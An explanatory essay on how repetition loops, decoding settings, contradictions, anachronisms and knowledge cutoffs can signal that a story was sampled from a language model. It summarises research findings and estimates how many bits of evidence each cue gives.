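If one of Talkie's Victorian ladies found a cell phone in her handbag, she could suspect a dream, a fever or a ghost. She might even suspect an author, since Pirandello's *Six Characters in Search of an Author* dates from 1921. The period also had some idea of machine-made text. In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), a professor has his students turn the handles of a frame full of words and write down any scraps of sentences that come up. But nothing in print before 1930 described a program that predicts the next word, so she could guess that some engine was composing her, but probably nothing more specific. Giving Talkie and a modern base model the same story about the phone would show how much of the usual remark comes from the phone and how much from having read about AI.

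GPT-3 was in a different position because its training text included discussions of GPT-2, which supplied both the hypothesis that a machine is writing and some idea of the likelihood ratio of a loop. Later models were trained on far more text about the subject, and post-training usually teaches them explicitly that they are AIs. When a user asks a chatbot for a Victorian story, the request is in the context, and it is far better evidence that a machine is writing than an anachronism such as a phone in the story.

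## Repetition and loops

A story that a model writes by sampling can get stuck in a loop, with a landlady, for example, repeating that the soup is cold until the text ends. Repetition is the sign of sampling that a model's training text is most likely to connect with language models, as the GPT-3 document that got stuck and then mentioned GPT-2 suggests. But characters in a long loop have little chance to comment on it, because each repeat makes the next one more likely.

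### How a loop builds

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. They tested 3,000 sentences, some from books, some from Wikipedia and some made of random words, repeating each one 100 times in the context of a 750-million-parameter model. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in the next copy. The probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off near a ceiling. Holtzman and colleagues had already found the same effect in GPT-2 Large, for nearly every phrase they tried.

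Sentences that started out more probable rose in probability faster and further as they were repeated. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produces such sentences. Given a paragraph about a lunar crater, the 2022 model wrote that the South Crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then kept repeating that sentence.

Whether a loop starts can depend on a word or two. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, generated 1,000 passages with a Llama model. Where each loop began, they replaced the first two tokens with other likely candidates and let the model continue. The share of looping passages fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling at 0.9, and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. So one transcript without loops is weak evidence of how prone a model is to looping.

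### Which settings lock it

Once a loop is running, the decoder can make it impossible to leave. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) call a position locked if the decoder can draw only the loop's next token. Under top-p sampling, this happens as soon as that token's probability reaches p. If p is 0.9 and "oranges" has probability 0.92, the decoder drops every other token and the probability of "oranges" becomes 1. Without truncation, some other token always has a chance of being drawn.

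Chen and Wang repeated sentences and short snippets up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven open models and calculated which ones were still locked over the last ten repeats.

| Setting | Still locked (range over eleven models) |
|---|---|
| No truncation | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 71–100% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 85–100% |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | 89–100% |
| Top-p 0.9 with a penalty that grows each time a token recurs | 0% |

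Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 repeats for half the sentences to reach 90% at every token.

A loop can also run to the token limit without locking. Chen and Wang asked models for structured output, such as tables, lists, logs and dialogue, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At the settings its developers recommend, Qwen3-4B looped to the limit in 59 of 360 attempts. It still did so in 53 at temperature 0.6 without truncation, where no loop can lock, and in 24 at temperature 1. The corresponding counts for Llama-3.1-8B were 54, 40 and 0.

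Models loop less in ordinary prose than in structured output. At the recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of its answers to prose-writing prompts and 21% of its answers to structured ones, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% and 16% respectively. A loop in a story from a current model at default settings is therefore fairly unusual, so it is worth checking the settings before treating one as typical.

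People who run open models locally often use a sampler called DRY, which Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) describe in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. It penalises any token that would extend a word-for-word copy of earlier text, and it roughly halved the loop rate in models of 70 and 120 billion parameters. To protect formatting, it doesn't match text across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks. Chen and Wang found that this lets some loops through. All 199 loops that survived DRY in their free-running tests had at most seven tokens between such marks. Short lines of dialogue fit this pattern, and 15 of the 21 test passages that stayed locked in a loop under DRY were dialogue. A story written with DRY may therefore loop mainly where its characters speak.

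### Two explanations

One explanation is that models pick up repetition from their training text. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) split each of five text collections into six parts, ordered by how repetitive the text was, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. The researchers then hid some of the repeated phrases from a model during training. With greedy decoding on Wikipedia text, this cut the share of two-word sequences that were repeats from 47% to 10%, compared with 3.6% in human text. Hiding the same number of random words reduced it only to 38%.

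The fix made the model worse at predicting real text, raising perplexity from 22 to 28. Human writers repeat themselves for good reasons. An article that has mentioned a general's overcoat buttons will probably mention them again, and a model that can't look back at the first mention has less information for predicting the next one.

The other explanation involves attention heads, the parts of the network that look back at earlier tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the mechanism with the sequence A B C A B. A head in an early layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so C carries a trace of B. At the second B, a later head called an induction head attends to the token with that trace, C, and makes C more likely to come next. In a loop, every token has an earlier copy for these heads to use. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports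 that models lose the ability to copy word for word when researchers disable these heads. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), some neurons also contribute, with those in middle layers detecting repeated patterns and those in higher layers amplifying copying.

The two explanations are compatible, since a network could learn to copy because its training text rewards copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) uses this link by training models on data in which copying never gives the right next token, to suppress both copying and repetition.

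Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, measured how often 17 fully trained models ended up repeating a single token forever. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and always chose the most probable next token, seeing only the last two. Among models of similar size trained on the same collection of text, the Pythia models ended in such a loop from 43% to 46% of the starting pairs, GPT-Neo from 5%, and two other families from at most 1%. Training text and model size together therefore don't determine how often a model ends in these loops.

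The census can't show what does, because the families also differ in training schedule, tokenizer and much else. It also can't refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training data and measured the result. A two-token window is also much shorter than a story, and when Vera Zúñiga widened it to sixteen tokens, the effect vanished in four of six models.

### Reasoning models brought loops back

By 2023 loops had become fairly rare in chatbots. They returned with reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers and a related 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped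 in 30%, although QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in only 4%. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping.

Pipis and colleagues suggest that a small model repeats itself when it can't tell which step comes next. Suppose the large model it learns from takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back over a known fact 30% of the time. If the small model can't distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones, training leads it to give each of the five 14%. The known fact keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable choice every time. A detective story could stall in the same way, with the detective going over old clues because the model can't work out the next one.

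Reasoning models differ from other models mainly in how often they loop on whole statements. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 tasks designed to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Open reasoning models fell into statement loops on 4% to 45% of the tasks, while base and instruction-tuned models did so on at most 3%. Loops of digits were common in all of these models. The strongest commercial models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 (both from 2025), looped on 5% to 7% of the tasks, nearly always in digits.

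Duan and colleagues also found that a model repeats the same few ideas in different sentences for a while before the sentences become identical. This looser repetition survives sampling better than word-for-word loops do. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured the share of failed solutions that kept restarting from a point already shown to be wrong. The share was 83% with greedy decoding and 48% with top-p sampling for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 52% and 38% for a 7-billion-parameter model. A reader of a story may therefore do better to look for a quarrel that keeps restarting than for a repeated sentence.

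### Scoring a passage

The usual score is the share of repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n words:

rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (number of n-grams)

Rep-2 is the share of two-word sequences in a passage that repeat an earlier one. "The postman knocked. The postman knocked. The postman knocked." contains eight two-word sequences, of which three are different, so its rep-2 is 62.5%. Rep-4, the same measure for four-word sequences, separates human text from loops more clearly. Li and colleagues measured a rep-4 of 0.3% in human Wikipedia text and 0.6% in human web text, against 33% and 68% for GPT-2 with greedy decoding. Those passages were short, and the score rises with length because longer texts reuse common phrases, so a fair comparison needs human text of the same length and genre.

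The second thing to record is the cycle length, the number of tokens before the text starts again. The measurement should allow for small changes between passes. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes loops in which a line number changes on every pass, so a search for exact repeats of the whole line finds nothing. A quick check is to run the passage through a file compressor, since repetitive text shrinks more. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses compressibility together with the share of distinct words.

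Researchers define loops differently. Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as looping if it ended with a phrase repeated three times. *Right On Q* (2026) requires about eight repeats in a row or 1,000 characters of stuck text, and Pipis and colleagues required a 30-token sequence to appear 20 times. GPT-3's six lines of "and" would count as a loop only under the first definition. The stricter definitions suit engineers who want to stop models wasting computing time, but a reader judging a character's remark should count short loops too, because a character is most likely to escape those.

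The counts by Holtzman and colleagues can be turned into bits of evidence by comparing each setting with human web text, 0.28% of which met their test for repetition.

| How GPT-2 Large wrote the passage | Passages ending in a loop | Evidence for this source over a human |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 8.0 bits |
| Temperature 0.7, top-k with k = 40 | 8.86% | 5.0 bits |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.36% | 0.4 bits |
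| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.22% | −0.3 bits |

The rates in the last two rows are too close to the human rate to be much evidence of machine sampling. A loop is strong evidence of sampling at a low temperature or with heavy truncation, but hardly any evidence of sampling at temperature 1. These rates come from an old, small model, and rates for newer models have to be measured separately.

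### Repetition on purpose

The human baseline also depends on genre. Consecutive repeated sentences make up 0.02% of the Wikipedia text that Xu, Liu and colleagues examined, but encyclopaedias contain few songs or poems with refrains. In a story, a refrain, a litany, a legal form or a letter read aloud twice can score like a loop on a measure of repetition. A user may also have asked for the repetition, or pasted a paragraph twice by accident.

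The labelling rules in *Right On Q* exclude several harmless kinds of repetition: a finite list of distinct cases, recurring headings, and a conclusion reached again in different words. For fiction, it also helps to look at the surrounding text. A refrain usually returns after a new verse, and a litany changes its first half while the response stays the same. In Stanley Kubrick's film *The Shining*, a woman finds page after page of her husband's typescript filled with one proverb and concludes that he has gone mad. A character who hears a neighbour repeat a sentence forty times could conclude the same, since madness is a much more common explanation in fiction than a language model.

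### From a loop to a remark

A loop can still make a remark about language models more likely, because pages that print a loop usually go on to explain it. *Learning to Break the Loop* prints the South Crater passage and then discusses why models get stuck. *AgentVQA* (2026) prints a model's description of someone placing triangle after triangle next to a circle and introduces it as a failure of reasoning models. A model trained on such pages may continue a loop with an explanation.

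A remark produced this way counts as noticing, but the likely speaker is a researcher writing a paper. For the landlady to say it, the model has to stay in the story, where characters usually respond to a repeated line with "You've already said that."

Resampling could show how often she gets further, as with the phone and the fan in the Victorian story. The experimenter would prepare two versions of the transcript, one with the sentence three times and the other with it once, and end both with a new line that opens with her name and a quotation mark. Adding that line takes the text out of the loop, so the model doesn't have to escape it by itself.

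### The chance to speak

In an ordinary transcript, the model has to leave a loop by itself, by drawing a different token at some position in the cycle. If the loop is 20 tokens long, each of its tokens has probability q, and the decoder doesn't truncate, the chance of leaving during one cycle is 1 − q^20.

| Probability of each loop token | Chance of leaving per cycle | Further repeats on average |
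|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88% | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 18% | 4.5 |
| 0.999 | 2% | about 50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.2% | about 500 |

With top-p at 0.9, the chance of leaving is zero in every row.

Real loops cover much of this range and go beyond it. Chen and Wang found that after 200 repeats, the median odds in favour of the loop's next token ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B. Most exits happen at the least likely token in the cycle, so loops are easier to leave than these medians suggest.

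The more probable the loop's tokens are, the more evidence each repeat gives and the less likely the loop is to end. Suppose the rival explanation is a human writing a litany, who stops after any given repeat with a chance of 1 in 5 (another invented number). If the loop tokens have probability 0.9999, the machine continues 99.8% of the time and the human 80%, so each repeat adds 0.32 bits in favour of the machine. Thirty repeats add nearly 10 bits, but there is only a 6% chance that the machine's loop would have ended within those thirty. If it does end and the landlady speaks, the ending is 100 times more probable from the human, which subtracts 6.6 bits and leaves her with about 3 in favour of the machine.

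At a token probability of 0.99, the loop has an 18% chance of ending at each repeat, so the character would not wait long for it to end. But a litany has a 20% chance, so each further repeat gives her almost no evidence (0.03 bits) that she is in a loop rather than a litany.

A model has more room to comment on a loop that changes a little on each pass. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page about Anthropic's system card (a developer's published report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pattern seen during training. The model set out to write one word, wrote another, remarked on the mistake and then made it again, expressing confusion and anger. In most cases it eventually recovered. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also covers answer thrashing, including emotion-related features that were active inside the model. The model commented on every pass, but its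 comments were about the wrong word, an obvious error to a reader who knows the right one.

### What the model's internal state shows

A model's internal activity can show that it is in a loop even when the text doesn't mention it. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity at each paragraph break to distinguish paragraphs inside a loop from ordinary reasoning. With greedy decoding, the classifier was right 90% to 94% of the time on four sets of questions. Duan and colleagues report over 99% accuracy in two other models, and saw the model's uncertainty drop sharply towards zero as the loop began.

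Xie and colleagues trained a separate classifier on labelled examples. Its success shows that information about the loop is present in the network, but not that the model uses it. This evidence is too weak to support their description of trapped models as "self-aware". With greedy decoding, 82% to 99% of the paragraphs after a loop began were repeats, so the models rarely escaped, whatever their internal state contained.

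The labels were also rough, because Xie and colleagues marked every paragraph after the start of a loop as part of it, even if the paragraph was new. On the contest problems at temperature 0.6, only 14% of the later paragraphs were repeats, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 78%. Some of its success elsewhere may come from detecting other changes that occur late in a long answer.

A model's internal mark for repetition also doesn't identify who is repeating. In the experiments with "I love oranges" and with Chen and Wang's test passages, people had written most of the sentences and the researchers had copied them out by hand, yet the models' confidence rose with every copy. A model reading the typescript from *The Shining* would probably show much the same rise. If a character's remark draws on this internal state, she has grounds for saying that the text is repeating itself. To infer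 that a machine wrote it, she also needs to know that machines are prone to repetition and to have some reason to rule out a person doing it deliberately.

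## Contradictions and sudden jumps

Raising the temperature stops most loops, but it also makes the decoder draw more unlikely tokens, and some of those make the story contradict itself. For example, an uncle who has died may come down to breakfast, and the model then has to write what his family says to him.

### How a break gets in

At any step of a story, many tokens would contradict what came before or change the subject, though each has a tiny probability. If their combined probability is 1% at each step, a 200-token passage will contain at least one of them 87% of the time. The 1% is an invented figure, the same one used earlier for unsuitable tokens.

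Current models must sample tokens that break the story much less than 1% of the time, or they couldn't write a coherent chapter. A 10,000-word story is roughly 13,000 tokens long. To have an even chance of finishing it without a break, a model has to keep the total probability of such tokens below about 1 in 19,000 at each step.

A lower temperature helps with this. The table is based on a step where the most likely token has a probability of 50%, five other good tokens have 9.8% each, and ten breaking tokens have 0.1% each. It assumes that all 200 steps have these same probabilities.

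| Setting (invented example) | Breaking tokens, per step | At least one in 200 tokens | Likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.09% | 17% | 67% |
| Temperature 1 | 1% | 87% | 50% |
| Temperature 1.3 | 3.3% | 99.9% | 40% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 51% |

At temperature 0.7, breaks become rare, but the most likely token gets two thirds of the probability instead of half, and text made of the most likely tokens tends to loop. Top-p works well here because every token that would cause a break is improbable, but it can't remove a wrong word that the model gives a high probability.

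*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) found the trade-off in real text. Trained crowd workers marked errors in 1,300 paragraphs of news without being told which were written by people and which by models. One GPT-3 paragraph about a rumoured Apple car listed some hirings, then named a 2015 conference and asked, "Another Monday?" GPT-3 did worst when it always took the most probable token, worse even than the smaller GPT-2 XL. It did best with the same method plus a penalty on repeated words, with about as few marked errors as the human paragraphs. So a low temperature prevents breaks if something else prevents the loops. *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?* (2023) reanalysed some of these GPT-3 passages and found that a high top-p produced more text that contradicted the prompt than a low one.

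Some recent models still fail when sampled without truncation. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) describes a collection of 8,000 four-chapter stories sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 1. Its creators also tried other models but dropped them because the models kept cutting stories short, repeating themselves or switching language unintentionally. A reader who judged machine fiction by the published collection would not see these failures.

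### How the model makes sense of a break

A contradiction or sudden jump changes which kinds of document the text resembles, and so what the model predicts next. For example, a family novel might describe Uncle Edwin's funeral in chapter two and have him come down to breakfast in chapter four. The table shows how the breakfast scene would shift the odds of each kind of document for a reader who weighed every possibility correctly.

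| Kind of document (all numbers invented) | Share before | Chance of the breakfast | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic novel, with a slip by the author | 97% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.6% |
| Ghost story, or the uncle faked his death | 2% | 1 in 50 | 66% |
| Dream or madness | 0.9% | 1 in 50 | 30% |
| Simulation | 0.09% | 1 in 50 | 3% |
| Printed sample from a language model | 0.01% | 1 in 50 | 0.3% |

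A model that predicted text this way would usually have the niece scream, or wake up. In about 3 continuations out of 100 the story would turn out to be set in a simulation, which is 33 times as often as before the breakfast. In about 1 in 300, the text would stop being a novel and become an article about language models. (The GPT-4 base model, in Janus's sessions, sometimes went further and ended the document.)

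A niece who says "I must be dreaming" or "none of this is real" has chosen an explanation that doesn't require a machine author, since human authors write ghost stories, dream stories and simulation stories. Her remark depends on the breakfast, so it counts as noticing. But the breakfast multiplied the odds of a simulation and of a language model by the same factor, so it gave her no reason to prefer one to the other.

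### Does its own text throw a model off?

An unlikely token is out of place in its context, but ten pages of machine-sampled text may not be. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue that the human's prompt is the out-of-place text, because the language a model has learned differs slightly from the language people write. They think the model is therefore unsure at first what the prompt calls for and falls back on general habits. As its own words fill the context, its uncertainty shrinks and its plan settles.

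In one test of this, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 64 random numbers drawn around a mean of 10 and asked it to continue the list. Its first number averaged −1.9 over 100 runs, and later ones moved towards 10. When it continued 64 numbers of its own instead, its first number averaged 9.4. Results at the other six means were mixed. Continuing its own numbers clearly brought the first number closer to the mean at 0 and 50, but left it slightly further away at 30 and −30. For the second model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, none of the seven differences was statistically significant.

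In the other experiment, the two models wrote 60 guesses at people's heights. Yan and his colleagues tried to predict each guess from the model's internal activity eight tokens earlier, and the predictions became much more accurate as the list grew. They interpreted this as the models settling on a plan. But the models always took the most probable token, which tends to produce loops, and a looping list would also become easier to predict.

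Yan and colleagues say they haven't tested free text. If the effect carries over to stories, a sudden jump is most likely just after the human's opening ends, and the text around a character is steadier on page ten than on page one. That is hard to reconcile with Janus's claim that generated text drifts further from what the model knows, although both could be true of different models or settings.

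### When the model loses track

Many contradictions start without an unlucky draw, since a model can give a high probability to the wrong name or date. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy in two Qwen models and found it higher in passages containing a contradiction than in the stories as a whole, by 12% in the larger model and 19% in the smaller. The paper concludes that the models do not err unknowingly. The comparison is too loose to support this, because a sentence that gives a name or a number may well be harder to predict than an average sentence even when it is right. Comparing the contradictions with correct names and numbers would show whether the higher entropy is specific to errors.

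Long stories may also contradict themselves because the model no longer has the earlier text. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash write stories of up to 100,000 words chapter by chapter. In one method, the model saw only an outline and a running summary, which it rewrote after each chapter. In one story, Dr Vale's birth year was 1961 in chapter 13 and "approximately 1963" in the summary, and chapter 38 gave the date as 6 February 1963. In another, a magic stone sang twice, the summary changed the singing to humming, and a later chapter described the stone as singing for the first time in ages.

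Wan and Chen's own method stores facts about each character in a structured record instead. This prevented some of the drift, but it could make a mistake permanent. One horror story introduced a Bishop Armitage and called him Bishop Haldane four chapters later. The new name went into the record, and the later chapters used it.

A reader with the whole novel can see both dates, but the model that wrote Dr Vale's lines in chapter 38 had no access to chapter 13 and saw only the second date, so the contradiction could not have prompted anything she said. A record of how a long story was made should therefore show what was in the context at each chapter. A model that can search earlier chapters may still not do so. Wan and Chen let GPT-5.6 Luna search them, and it almost never did.

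### How often it happens

Counts of contradictions in generated stories depend heavily on the judge. Li, Guo and colleagues asked a range of models for 2,000 stories each, with a target length of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and had another model search them for 19 types of contradiction. GPT-5 did best, with 0.1 contradictions per 10,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.5, and the worst models had more than 3. Wan and Chen used the same 19 types and the same way of counting, but a different judge, and found 5.4 per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna, about fifty times the figure for GPT-5. A later model in the series is unlikely to be fifty times worse, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference in judges.

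Wan and Chen's judge caught all 120 contradictions they had planted in stories, but those were obvious. It also reported a contradiction of the expected type in 25% of control passages that had none. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), an automatic judge reported eight contradictions in 36 generated stories. Human readers rejected four of them and found only one that the judge had missed.

Human readers miss many contradictions. Li, Guo and colleagues planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories and paid two professional web novelists to find them. On average, the novelists found 14% of them, and only 7% of the contradictions in details such as names and quantities. An automatic judge found 55%. Someone who reads a transcript once and notices no contradictions has therefore learned little about how many it contains.

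Neither benchmark includes human stories, so neither can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) measured rates for both human and model text in *Finding Flawed Fictions*. They asked several models to summarise fairy tales and other old human-written stories or retell them in a modern setting, then ran one detector (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second pass to check its findings) on the originals and the new versions.

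| Generated text | Flagged in human originals | Flagged in generated versions | Evidence for a machine if flagged | If not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retellings, best model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 14% | 27% | 0.9 bits | −0.2 bits |
| Retellings, worst model (GPT-4o-mini) | 14% | 53% | 1.9 bits | −0.9 bits |
| Summaries, best model (GPT-4o) | 31% | 45% | 0.5 bits | −0.3 bits |

Even in the worst case, a flagged plot hole multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by less than four. This is partly because the detector makes mistakes. It was right 74% of the time on a test where guessing scores 50%, and models of this kind sometimes mistook a character's bluff or ordinary fairy-tale magic for an error. Such mistakes bring the flag rates for human and machine text closer together, so a real plot hole may be stronger evidence than a flag.

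The summarizing and retelling tasks make plot holes weaker evidence here, because a model that invents its own plot has no original to garble. One summary said that a dragon was in a year-long sleep and then had it chase the prince, because the model had left out the scene where its brothers wake it. A typical problem in the retellings was a horse that talks to its owner in a modern town without surprising anyone. The human stories were also published ones, which probably contain fewer slips than first drafts. A plot hole would be even weaker evidence of machine text if the alternative were a person who posts unrevised chapters online.

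### Which breaks tell a reader something

Human authors lose track of details that don't affect the plot. Sclar and colleagues mention the best-known case, Dr Watson's war wound, which Arthur Conan Doyle put in the shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in the leg in another. Mismatched quantities were the most common contradiction in the stories that Wan and Chen's models wrote in one go, at about 1.6 per 10,000 words for each model. Human authors also get ages, dates and distances wrong, but nobody has used the same judge to measure how often. If the human rate is similar, a wrong birthday is not evidence that a machine wrote the text.

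A contradiction is more informative when it concerns something the author could hardly have forgotten. If Uncle Edwin is alive again two chapters after his funeral and nobody reacts, a human author is a poor explanation, though not an impossible one, since authors reorder chapters and some serials have several writers. A contradiction is also more informative when the conflicting passages are close together. Among the contradictions that Li, Guo and colleagues collected, those about geography were on average 31% of the story's length apart. In one of their stories, a twin's eyes were blue and then, eleven paragraphs later, emerald like his brother's. A human could also make that mistake, but would be less likely to than if the passages were three hundred pages apart.

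Losing track of who is speaking is a similar case. Human authors also miscount turns in a long exchange without names, but it's much stranger if the landlady asks a question and then, by name, answers it as though the postman had asked. The closest error Wan and Chen counted is a confused narrative viewpoint, such as a switch from "she" to "I" within a scene, which appeared 0.13 times per 10,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.01 times with GPT-5.6 Luna. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so a story without any is no evidence of a human author. The same is probably true of a switch of language in mid-sentence. It would be strong evidence of a machine author, at least in a story with no bilingual characters, but most machine stories don't contain such a switch.

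None of these breaks has a measured rate in both human and machine fiction, so any estimate of how many bits of evidence one provides would be a guess.

A character's remark can also weaken the evidence that prompted it. If Uncle Edwin is at breakfast and nobody mentions that he is dead, the scene looks like a mistake, and a reader has good reason to suspect that a machine wrote it. But if his niece says that none of this can be real, the scene looks like the start of a story about his impossible return, which a human could have planned.

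## Dates, objects out of their time and the knowledge cutoff

An otherwise consistent story can still clash with the calendar in three ways, which readers often confuse. An anachronism is an object, phrase or attitude that doesn't belong to the story's period, such as a cell phone in a Victorian story. A horizon is a date after which a story set "now" mentions nothing new, such as an event, a product or a prime minister. A date conflict is a mismatch between the date a story states and what its speakers know, as when a man holding a 2026 newspaper wonders who will win the 2024 election.

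### Anachronisms

Current models are trained on far more text about modern life than about Victorian life. According to Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), such a model may put present-day knowledge, assumptions, styles and norms into writing about a period where they don't belong, even with careful prompting or tuning. Training on a few hundred period examples produced a fairly good imitation of period style, but the researchers doubt that such training would remove the risk.

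Models now handle a period's facts better than its style of writing. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark covering 1831 to 1930, recent reasoning models scored over 90% on filling gaps in texts and on knowledge of the period, but no model scored above 71.7% on writing tasks, such as composing a passage that might have appeared in a given context. A Victorian story by a recent model is therefore probably more likely to contain a modern phrase, such as a lady "reaching out" to her solicitor, than a factual error, such as the lady phoning him.

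A dictionary with dated quotations will show when a phrase came into print, and the rest of the story will show whether the anachronism serves the plot. Careless or indifferent human authors also produce anachronisms. A clock strikes three in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, which is set long before striking clocks existed. Editors and librarians add anachronisms too. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", a leftover from scanning. A human-written Victorian novel copied from the same archive could also contain it.

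### The horizon

A model can set a story in the present day, but the real events in it come from training text that stops at the cutoff. Talkie's training text, for example, should end on 31 December 1930, and according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. A cutoff one year ago is much harder to notice, because the only sign a reader could find is that a year's news is missing.

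A model's knowledge often thins out before its cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find dates where the average dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, whose cutoff Anthropic gives as January 2025, averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Topical references in its stories could therefore become rarer almost two years before they stop.

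Where a model's knowledge ends also depends on the kind of knowledge. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on US inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, though its developer states a cutoff of December 2023. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, the same model's scores dropped in February and September 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that the real cutoff may also be up to a few months later than the stated one. It recommends using the release date as a firm upper limit, unless someone has since put newer information into the model's standing instructions.

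To find a horizon, a reader can list everything datable in the transcript (events, prices, products, office-holders) and note the latest item. The lack of anything more recent is weak evidence when the story has little to do with the news. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a human writing about the present mentions something from the past two years in one chapter out of five. Ten chapters would then contain no such mention 11% of the time, so the gap gives at most 3.2 bits in favour of a horizon. A human who drafted the novel two years ago and hasn't revised it since would leave the same gap, and so would one who avoids topical references because they age badly.

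### Why the horizon is hard to see from inside

A reader who knows about later events can find the cutoff by noticing that the text leaves them out. The model that predicts a character's lines has no information about those events, so it can't detect the gap. It also can't check news dated after its cutoff, so a true headline and an invented one are equally plausible to it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a collection of about ten thousand false facts and puts those dated after the model's cutoff in a separate category, because the model has no prior belief for them to overcome.

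The model therefore needs something in its context from after the cutoff, such as a date, a document or a speaker who knows more. A partial exception is that a model may have learned that developers release models some time after the cutoff, and can infer that the present is probably later than its latest memories. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with a declared cutoff of July 2024. But this inference is about how people use chatbots, and a postman in a village story would need a reason to apply it to himself.

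When text from after the cutoff appears in the context, the model's probabilities respond to it. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how well models predicted *New York Times* articles from successive months. For models whose web data ended in early 2020, perplexity began to rise at about that point. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ran a similar test with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Talkie's surprisal rose for events after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In both experiments, the researchers supplied the later text and read the probabilities themselves, so neither tested whether a character would remark on it.

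### Models trained only on old text

Families of models with deliberately early cutoffs make it possible to test whether the latest event in a story depends on the model's cutoff. Someone could give every model in a family the same opening, set "today", and compare the latest events in the stories. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists several other families, including TiMaGPT (twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022) and Ranke-4B (cutoffs from 1913 to 1946). Small models may be too weak for this test. Qian and colleagues found that early-cutoff models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters answered questions about dated facts at chance level, whether the facts came from before or after their cutoffs.

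Text from after the cutoff also gets into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* reports a test in which several such models explained 1,744 historical events and another AI model judged the answers. The table uses the looser of the test's two standards, which requires an answer to give correct information that isn't in the question, but not the right year.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff it could explain | Events after the cutoff it could explain |
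|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (post-trained) | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (one of two post-trained versions) | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

When the judge also required the right year, the leak rate was at most 0.1%. The weaker models' low rates are little evidence that they have no leaks, since a model that can explain hardly any events from its own period would rarely reveal a leak even if it had one.

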